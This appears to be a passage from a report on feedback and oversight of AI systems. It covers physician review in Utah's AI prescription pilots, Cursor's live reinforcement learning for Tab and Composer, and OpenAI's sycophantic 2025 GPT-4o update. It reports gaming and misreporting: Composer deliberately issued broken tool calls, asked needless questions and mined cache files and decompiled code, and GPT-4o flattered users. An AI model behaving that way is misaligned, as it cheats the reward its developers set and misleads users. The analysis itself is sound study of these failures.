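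An earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, started in January 2026 and covers only renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up the latest version of the prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and applies clinical guidelines. It may renew the prescription for up to 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it may not change the treatment or handle controlled substances.

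Both companies begin with close supervision and then loosen it:

| | Nolla, new prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each one first | first 100 patients | first 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | about 500 more patients, daily | next 1,000 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | weekly | monthly, 5–10% of renewals |

Doctronic's numbers come from the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Nolla's come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and from Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser. Fadul told KSL that doctors would then review the "next approximately 500 patients". Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says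 this stage covers the "first 500 prescriptions", which could mean only 400 after the first 100.

### Approval, later review and sampling

If a physician has to approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it, any mistake the physician notices won't reach the patient. But the patient has to wait, and the company needs a doctor available whenever people use the app. If each review took three minutes, Nolla's first 100 patients would require five hours of a physician's time.

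Reviewing a prescription after it is issued takes the same three minutes, so 500 patients would need 25 hours. It is more convenient, though, because the patient gets the prescription at once and the physician can review a day's cases in one sitting. If the physician finds a mistake, the prescription will already have gone out, but the physician can call the patient the next day. That is probably soon enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but it may not be for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, if the patient has just started another drug that makes bleeding more likely.

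Only sampling saves much expert time. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a week. A physician could check 50 of them in two and a half hours, while checking all of them would take 50 hours. If 1% of the prescriptions are wrong, ten patients a week get a wrong one, but the physician will see only about one every two weeks, so sampling does almost nothing for those patients. It is much better for catching a sudden rise in errors. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include an error, though about 100 patients would have received a wrong prescription that week. Doctronic's prescriptions are sampled monthly, so the same fault could go unnoticed for four times as long.

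The state therefore has to be fairly sure that errors are rare and mild before it lets a company move to sampling. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the renewals pilot. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

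The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the system has to ask whether the drug is still working, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. The physician review is a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it stops applying once the approval stage ends. The medical problem that worried the board is also hard to detect by counting errors, because a reviewer who asks only whether a renewal is safe will approve an old blood-pressure drug that a doctor seeing the patient afresh might have replaced.

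### How much a clean record proves

If the system makes a mistake in a share p of cases, and the reviewer notices every mistake, the chance of finding none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If Nolla gave 1% of patients the wrong treatment, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no errors in 100 reviews, so Nolla could finish its approval stage with a perfect record.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible when reviews have found no errors. By convention, this is the rate at which an error-free set of reviews would occur one time in twenty, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews.

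| Reviews without an error | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate | Same, if reviewers notice half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Nolla's 500 later reviews therefore provide much stronger evidence than its 100 approvals, although the approvals better protect the patients involved. For a mild cream, an error rate of up to 0.6% may well be acceptable.

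Doctronic reviews more patients, but they are spread across far more drugs. Its 250 approvals average 1.3 for each of 192 drugs, which range from vitamin D to blood thinners. If ten of the 250 patients were taking a blood thinner and the reviewers found no mistakes, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The contract counts 250 patients in all, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That stricter rule would largely solve the problem.

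All of this assumes the system stays the same. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promises regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and each update makes the earlier reviews somewhat less relevant. A company that changes the underlying model should arguably go back to requiring physicians' approval for a while, or at least to having them review every case.

Real records are also unlikely to show physicians agreeing with every prescription. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreement would be under 2%. If physicians record no disagreements during the approval stage, the state should ask whether they were paying attention.

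Many disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same patient. Utah's renewals pilot sensibly accounts for this by having Doctronic grade each disagreement for risk with a published scoring method. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated none above "minor-to-moderate", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The pilot was still in its approval stage, so these results show how the system performs under a doctor's supervision. The proposal lists physician agreement as a measure for judging the pilot but sets no minimum level.

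### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

A reviewer who has approved 96 sensible prescriptions may not check the 97th carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how far doctors follow bad AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only sound advice.

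The trial was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than they would be at work because written cases carry no risk to a patient. On the other hand, half of the flawed group's cases contained an error. Errors should be much rarer in Utah, and rare errors are usually harder to notice.

A reviewer can also lose the skill to recognise mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors there then used the tool on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

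The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The study included only 19 doctors, all very experienced, so the effect on beginners could be larger or smaller. Its main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload or some other change at the centres could have caused part of it.

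The study is only indirect evidence about Utah, because finding a growth on a moving image is quite different from checking a prescription for acne cream. The Utah physicians also still get the severe and complicated cases, which may maintain their skills. But they will be sampling the routine cases, which they will no longer treat themselves.

If reviewers notice only a share d of mistakes, the highest plausible error rate after a clean record is about 3 / (n × d). The last column of the table assumes d is one half. Utah could estimate d by planting known errors, as the designers of the ADAPT system for correcting office agents recommend. For example, Nolla could mix 20 invented patients with unsuitable prescriptions into the 500 later reviews. If the physicians caught 16, d would be about 80%, and the highest plausible error rate after a clean record on the real patients would be about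 0.75% rather than 0.6%. An estimate from only 20 planted cases is rough, but much better than assuming that physicians catch every mistake.

The companies could also ask physicians to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. This would make the agreement rate more trustworthy, because a doctor who sees the system's answer first is more likely to agree with it. It takes longer than approving a suggestion, so it would make most sense for a small share of cases.

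The reviewers also have ties to the companies whose AI they check. Fadul advises Nolla and is on the physician team overseeing its pilot, and Doctronic's physicians review its renewals. Both companies benefit if the reviews go smoothly, though the reviewers may be entirely conscientious. Nolla's contract allows for state-vetted outside auditors, who would be the obvious choice to plant the errors.

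### When software does the checking

One expert can supervise much more AI work when they don't have to notice every mistake, as programming shows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how AI agents moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The old version had about 535,000 lines of code, and the agents finished in 11 days with one engineer supervising them.

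Even at ten hours a day, the engineer would have had to read 81 lines a minute, which is too fast for anyone to review code, so software tests did much of the checking. Like approval before an action, a test can reject faulty code before anyone uses it, but it can be repeated with almost no effort and no fatigue.

Doctronic also uses an AI model to review every patient interaction, which could free physicians to look at the suspicious cases. But this check relies on one model to judge another's work, and both may miss the same problems. No computer test can determine whether a cream will suit a patient, or whether a patient with depression should stay on the same drug for another 90 days.

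### Who is liable and who keeps the corrections

A patient harmed by either system can still sue. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preserves injured people's legal remedies. Nolla's agreement with the same office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause.

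Under the renewals agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a physician for relying on the AI system if the physician's only role is to be the named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient. The agreement doesn't protect physicians from malpractice suits. It also may not cover a physician who reviews a renewal carelessly and approves it, because that physician has done more than serve as the named prescriber. If it doesn't, doctors who check the system's work face a greater risk of discipline than those who don't, which is the wrong incentive for a scheme that depends on careful checking.

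Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device, and if so whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot started. She also questioned whether an AI tool may prescribe such drugs or only licensed humans may.

Each time a physician overrules the system, the company gains a correction like those ADAPT stores for training. Doctronic's proposal includes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols", but doesn't specify whether physicians' corrections count as clinical outcomes. The agreement bars Doctronic from using patients' data for "advertising or other commercial purposes", even with names removed, and training a commercial product on that data might fall under the ban. Nolla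 may not sell or transfer patients' data to outsiders, with some exceptions, but that clause does not stop it from training its own system on the data.

If the companies do train on physicians' corrections, they will get fewer of them as supervision loosens. Suppose physicians would overrule 1% of Doctronic's renewals. Reviewing all 10,000 renewals would produce 100 corrections, while reviewing 5% to 10% of them would produce five to ten. Inattentive review would be worse for training than having few corrections, because every bad prescription the reviewers approved would enter the training data as a good one.

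Patients will keep providing information long after the physicians have cut back their supervision. Nolla's patients check in every week, so the company can see whether their skin is improving. This evidence is easy to collect, covers every patient instead of a sample, and reflects the result of the treatment rather than a doctor's opinion of it. But it is hard to interpret, because acne often gets better or worse on its own, and patients who are unhappy with a $4.99 subscription may cancel without saying why.

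## Cursor's training loop built from user behaviour

Programmers accept or reject an AI tool's work within seconds, many times a day. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, uses these decisions to train its models. Its autocomplete system, Tab, tries to predict the user's next action whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. If its confidence in the prediction is high enough, Tab shows it as a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type.

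Most AI developers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a much faster routine. Cursor releases new versions of Tab to users throughout the day and trains each one on how users responded to the previous version. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects these responses quickly.

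### When autocomplete should stay silent

A wrong suggestion is worse than none, because the programmer has to stop and read it. Sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next. For example, someone who has just opened an empty file might be about to write anything.

GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, dealt with this by adding a filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that a small separate model gave each situation a score based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so it included a penalty for interrupting in the reward.

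In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When p is 0.40, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average, so it is better than showing nothing. When p is 0.10, showing it loses 0.15 on average, so Tab does better to show nothing. The break-even point is 0.25. Training for the highest average reward should make Tab behave as if it had estimated p and compared it with 0.25, without anyone programming in that threshold or supplying p.

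The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. To match Copilot's 15%, Cursor would use 0.85 and −0.15. Someone at Cursor has to choose t by judging how annoying a wrong suggestion is, which can't be determined from a record of keypresses. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and Tab's ability to jump to another place in the code and suggest more changes there.

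This reward depends only on what the user did, whereas a rubric scores what an answer contains. Tab still receives 0.75 if a programmer accepts a line with a bug in it, and it loses 0.25 if a programmer rejects a correct line because they prefer their own variable names.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, the family of techniques behind the update rule given near the beginning. The textbook form is

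∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the change in the parameters that would raise it fastest. For Tab, s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action (showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing), and the reward R replaces Ψ. The other term, as before, is the change that would make Tab's action more likely. E means that the training software averages the product of the two over many cases.

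Tab has to act partly at random for this training to work. If it always did the same thing in the same situation, Cursor could never learn from users' reactions that a different action would have worked better. GRPO, the method that compares several memos on one borrower, doesn't suit autocomplete because a user sees and reacts to only one suggestion at a time. Showing no suggestion earns a reward of zero, which gives Tab a baseline to compare each suggestion with.

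The formula holds only if the actions in the average come from the model being updated. Suppose Tab used to show a suggestion 80% of the time after an opening bracket, and one update cuts this to 20%. The old data now contains four times as many of these suggestions as the new version would make, and further training on it would keep correcting behaviour that the update has mostly removed. Developers can give old data less weight, but this adjustment gets less reliable as the two versions differ more. It also can't show how a user would have reacted to a suggestion that the old version never made.

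Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. After each update, it has to release the new version to users and observe what they do. In September 2025 each step took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for Tab to handle 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson and colleagues thought Cursor could still make the cycle much faster.

### Fewer interruptions

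The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but suppose it was 25%:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
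| Rejected | 750 | 537 |
| Total reward in the simple example | 0 | +55 |

Users would get three more useful suggestions and 213 fewer useless ones. The gain is almost entirely in interruptions avoided, which is what the reward was designed to produce. (If the 28% meant percentage points, the acceptance rate would have gone from 25% to 53% and accepted suggestions would have risen by two-thirds. But the 21% is a relative change, so the 28% probably is too.)

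This is an improvement for people who type all day, but it doesn't mean that Tab got better at writing code. It also doesn't show that users' reactions are better training data than paid ratings, because Cursor compared the new model only with its predecessor.

Outsiders have found the method hard to test because they lack the users. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, rebuilt the loop around an open-source coding assistant called Continue. Their version counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user presses Tab within ten seconds, so if a careful programmer takes longer to read a suggestion before accepting it, it counts as rejected. The team had too little real use to learn from, so for the experiment they had an AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10 instead.

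A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test problems, overtaking a model from the same family about 20 times its size, which scored 6.5. The training software evidently works. But an AI judge, DeepSeek, provided both the feedback and the test scores, so the result is evidence that a model can learn to get higher scores from DeepSeek. It doesn't show whether programmers would have accepted the model's suggestions.

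### From suggestions to an agent

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. If a user asked for a password reset page, Composer would read the relevant files, run commands and edit several files before replying, so a single keypress couldn't capture the user's reaction to all of that work.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that software in the user's editor records interactions and translates them into signals. They don't describe the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. The outcomes they report include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction.

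Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version of Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real programming problems, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Users get these versions through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

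Jackson and colleagues used real users' behaviour because the user is the hardest part of programming to simulate. A simulated computer can run commands just as a real one would, but a simulated user is another AI model that makes its own mistakes. An agent trained with it may learn to suit a kind of user who doesn't exist.

This way of using feedback is unusual. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, describes current practice as "largely passive and offline", meaning that developers mostly extract feedback from old logs and use it in the next round of training. It also calls users' feedback particularly valuable because users are responding to what the agent did on a real task.

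Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the old version and another the new one:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 81.8%. A test would need about 7,300 edits in each group, by the standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Cursor could collect those 14,600 edits quickly, but experts would need more than 2,400 hours to review them at ten minutes each.

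The first two outcomes improved together, which is reassuring. A model could have more of its edits kept by attempting only easy ones, but users would then probably complain more. However, an edit can also stay in the code because nobody read it. This will probably happen more often as agents write more of a program, making the share of edits kept a poorer guide to quality.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

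Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without writing better code, both made possible by how Cursor designed the reward.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, presumably because such examples seemed to be of little use for training. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

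Suppose that Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time, and gets +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing because it is thrown out. Training never encourages broken calls directly, but the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so when training makes honest attempts less likely, it makes everything else more likely, including broken calls. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for an honest attempt.

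Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This shortcut was harder to spot because Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking stayed advantageous however many questions Composer asked. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

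With a reward of +1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for one the user undoes and 0 for a question, Composer should ask whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Tab learned to stay silent through the same arithmetic. Silence in autocomplete doesn't set the user back, because they were going to type the line anyway. But when a user asks an agent for a password page and it responds with a question, the page still hasn't been built.

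Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Jackson and colleagues don't say exactly how they changed it. One possible fix is a penalty for each question. If the penalty were 0.3, Composer would attempt an edit with a 40% chance of success, because the edit earns −0.2 on average and asking earns −0.3. But if the penalty were too high, Composer would guess even when the request made no sense.

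Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation "simply posts a higher score", whereas real users want their work done and will object, which makes each attempted hack something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

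That last step assumes what Cursor needs to find out. The broken calls and the needless questions both raised a reward that failed to capture what users wanted. Cursor's staff were watching the rate of edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that a flood of complaints exposed the questions. A hack that users enjoy, such as flattery, would produce no complaints.

Simulated training also gives developers more ways to catch cheating than Jackson and colleagues suggest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks in simulated tasks where Composer had to rebuild missing code. In one, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's definition. In the other, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct outside software. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools, without help from users.

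### The people in the loop

No one has to grade individual edits in this loop, but Cursor's staff still decide what counts as a good edit. They chose to treat a surviving edit as a success, they write the formula that turns reactions into rewards, and they maintain the tests that a new version must pass. An engineer's decision about how to handle broken tool calls affects how Composer learns from every conversation that contains one, while an expert's rubric for a credit memo affects how a model learns from one task.

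Live training supplements training in simulated coding environments, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the main way that models like Composer learn. Cursor has kept expanding the simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, that version had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, and its post-training used more computing than the original training of the model it was built on. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

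To create one type of artificial task, Cursor starts with a real program that has many tests. An agent removes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working, and Composer has to rebuild the feature. The original tests, which programmers most likely wrote for their own use, then show whether Composer succeeded.

Cursor also trains Composer 2.5 on individual mistakes because, as with the credit memos, a single reward for a whole attempt doesn't show where things went wrong. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so if Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist but recovers and finishes the task, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. Unlike a deleted edit, the hint shows the model what to do differently, making it less likely to choose the wrong tool. Training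 then moves the model's behaviour without the hint towards its behaviour with it, at that step only.

Simulated practice environments must be realistic as well as numerous. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that they must mimic a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation. Training on interactions with real users avoids this problem.

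Composer 2.5 did well in outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that its fast version cost an average of $0.44 per task on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Anthropic's own tool. But the artificial tasks, the hints and the underlying model (Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot) could all have contributed to Composer 2.5's performance. No published experiment isolates the effect of users' reactions, and the best evidence for that effect is still the A/B test on Composer 1.5.

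### Users compared with hired experts

Users and hired experts supply different things, and the cheaper source isn't always the better value:

| | Cursor's users | Hired experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | little for each reaction, and many users pay for the product | usually $200 to $2,000 for a task |
| Volume | over 400 million Tab requests a day | about 900 tasks in Surge's rubric experiment |
| Delay | within an hour for most Composer edits | days or weeks |
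| Expertise | unchecked, but users know what they wanted | checked, but the problem is usually someone else's |
| Consent | a privacy setting | a contract, with pay |
| What they can't see | the reward, or the effect of their own reactions | often the client's name and how it uses their work |

A user's reaction costs Cursor little to collect, but it doesn't stay useful for long. Training needs on-policy data, so Cursor uses reactions to one version of Composer to make the next, then has to collect new ones. A rubric stays useful until its task becomes too easy. One that cost $1,000 and has scored 100,000 attempts has cost one cent per attempt, excluding the cost of running the grader model. A rubric also checks many things at once, rather than recording only whether a user accepted a suggestion.

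Experts can test a model before anyone relies on it, but users can react only to a version they are already using. Cursor's tests should catch an update that is obviously worse, but if the tests miss a problem, users find out in the middle of their work, much as a Utah patient would under the later stages of supervision.

Users of coding tools are often skilled, and they have an advantage over any outside grader because they know what they were trying to build and how the rest of the program works. An outside expert might mark down an edit for avoiding a popular library without knowing that the team had banned it. But the loop counts approval from beginners as well as senior engineers, and Jackson and colleagues mention no adjustment for skill.

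Users also react before they know everything that matters. Suppose Composer writes a login page that accepts a blank password. The page looks right and works when the user types a password, so the user keeps the edit without complaint, and within an hour the loop has recorded a success. A security specialist would have included the blank password in a rubric or test from the start. If a customer discovers the hole six months later, Cursor will have replaced the version of Composer that wrote the page and can no longer correct it with on-policy data.

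Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. A user who returns after several hours will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. These reactions will be fewer but should be easier to interpret. User signals would then be more like an expert's verdict, but would lose some of their advantage in speed and volume.

Few other products could run such a loop today. Jackson and colleagues warn that even fresh data is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. If the bank's agent drafted 50 credit memos a week, the bank would need more than five years to collect the 14,600 reactions required just to detect an improvement as small as Composer's. Its lending policy would change several times in that period. A few credit officers would improve the agent much sooner by writing down what they want.

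### What users agree to

Users can stop Cursor from training on their data by turning on a setting called Privacy Mode. If it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions", which would include accepting and deleting suggestions. Cursor's terms of September 2026, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes, rule out training on users' content without their explicit agreement.

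Individual users explicitly choose whether to allow training when they create an account, but they can make that choice carelessly. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident. If someone writing a guide to the privacy settings did this, many other people probably have too. Hired experts know that they are training a model, though they may work under poor terms.

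Companies get more protection because, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and an administrator can stop members from turning it off. The training data therefore comes mainly from people who left the mode off. They probably include many students, hobbyists and freelancers, and relatively few programmers at banks. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, but an organisation that wants one would presumably have to let Cursor train on its staff's work first.

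The person who agrees to share code may also not own it. A freelancer with an individual account can leave Privacy Mode off while working on a client's program, and the client may never learn that its code became training data. Contractors who upload files from previous jobs create the same problem, but they choose each file, while the freelancer shares the client's code just by working in Cursor.

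A user can turn on Privacy Mode to keep their data out of training and still receive a version of the model shaped that morning by other people's reactions. Cursor's posts explain the method in unusual detail for the industry, but a user who notices Composer asking more questions than it did last week can't tell whether their request was unclear or the training reward was faulty.

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 14 August, SpaceX completed an all-stock purchase of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, at an implied value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026). Cursor (2026) told customers that the deal would bring far more computing power, which would lead to more capable models at lower cost.

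The two companies had already combined their data to train Grok 4.5 together, which came out on 8 July according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with their code and with AI agents. Cursor describes this data as a dataset, so using it is closer to the common practice of learning from old logs than to Composer's five-hour loop.

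Cursor's engineers also helped create Grok 4.5's practice tasks. They specified problems and how to verify solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. An earlier copy of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement and has removed the code from the training data for future models. Cursor also uses CursorBench as one of the tests for deciding whether a new Composer is fit for release, so a similar leak in the live loop could let a worse version through.

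Some observers worried about Cursor's change of owner before it happened. Penn (2026), in *Warning*, compared Cursor's terms with xAI's and judged Cursor's privacy protection significantly stronger for customers without an enterprise contract. Penn, who is not a lawyer, advised those with private data in Cursor to request deletion before the sale closed.

The written rules on training have stayed much the same. In July Cursor added SpaceXAI to the companies whose data-retention policies users should read, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded. The same revision removed a statement about sharing prompts with the providers of models that users select, along with a footnote that had exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025 from that statement. Older users lost their written exemption, but because the statement itself was also removed, it is unclear whether they lost any protection. In September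 Cursor added Meta to the list, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026).

A data policy also depends on the company following it internally. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers found a potential problem while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX's AI unit launched in August. The investigation doesn't prove that any confidential data reached SpaceX. But Grok Bot handles data separately from the editor, and when users ask whether Privacy Mode covers it, Cursor says only that the mode protects their code in the editor.

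Cursor may be phasing out Composer. In July it promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size, but by November the model menu on its *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. Cursor says Grok 4.7, a later model from the same partnership, is suited to documents, spreadsheets and presentations as well as code. People who let Cursor learn from their programming in 2025 agreed to help improve a code editor's AI features and models, and they may now be helping SpaceX build an agent for office work.

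## The 2025 ChatGPT update trained partly on user ratings

Cursor infers what programmers think of its suggestions from what they do with them. ChatGPT users can also rate responses directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI made those ratings part of the reward used to train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

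### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI's reward combines scores for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and gave the model fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

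OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so exactly how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that teams inside the company concluded more bluntly that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

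Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited it. Fortune quoted a passage from these rules saying that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them".

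OpenAI also has experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before the release.

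OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

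The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. One likely reason is that OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that GPT-4o learned from their choices. They also report that test versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved at science or reasoning, but the model was popular with users, so engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

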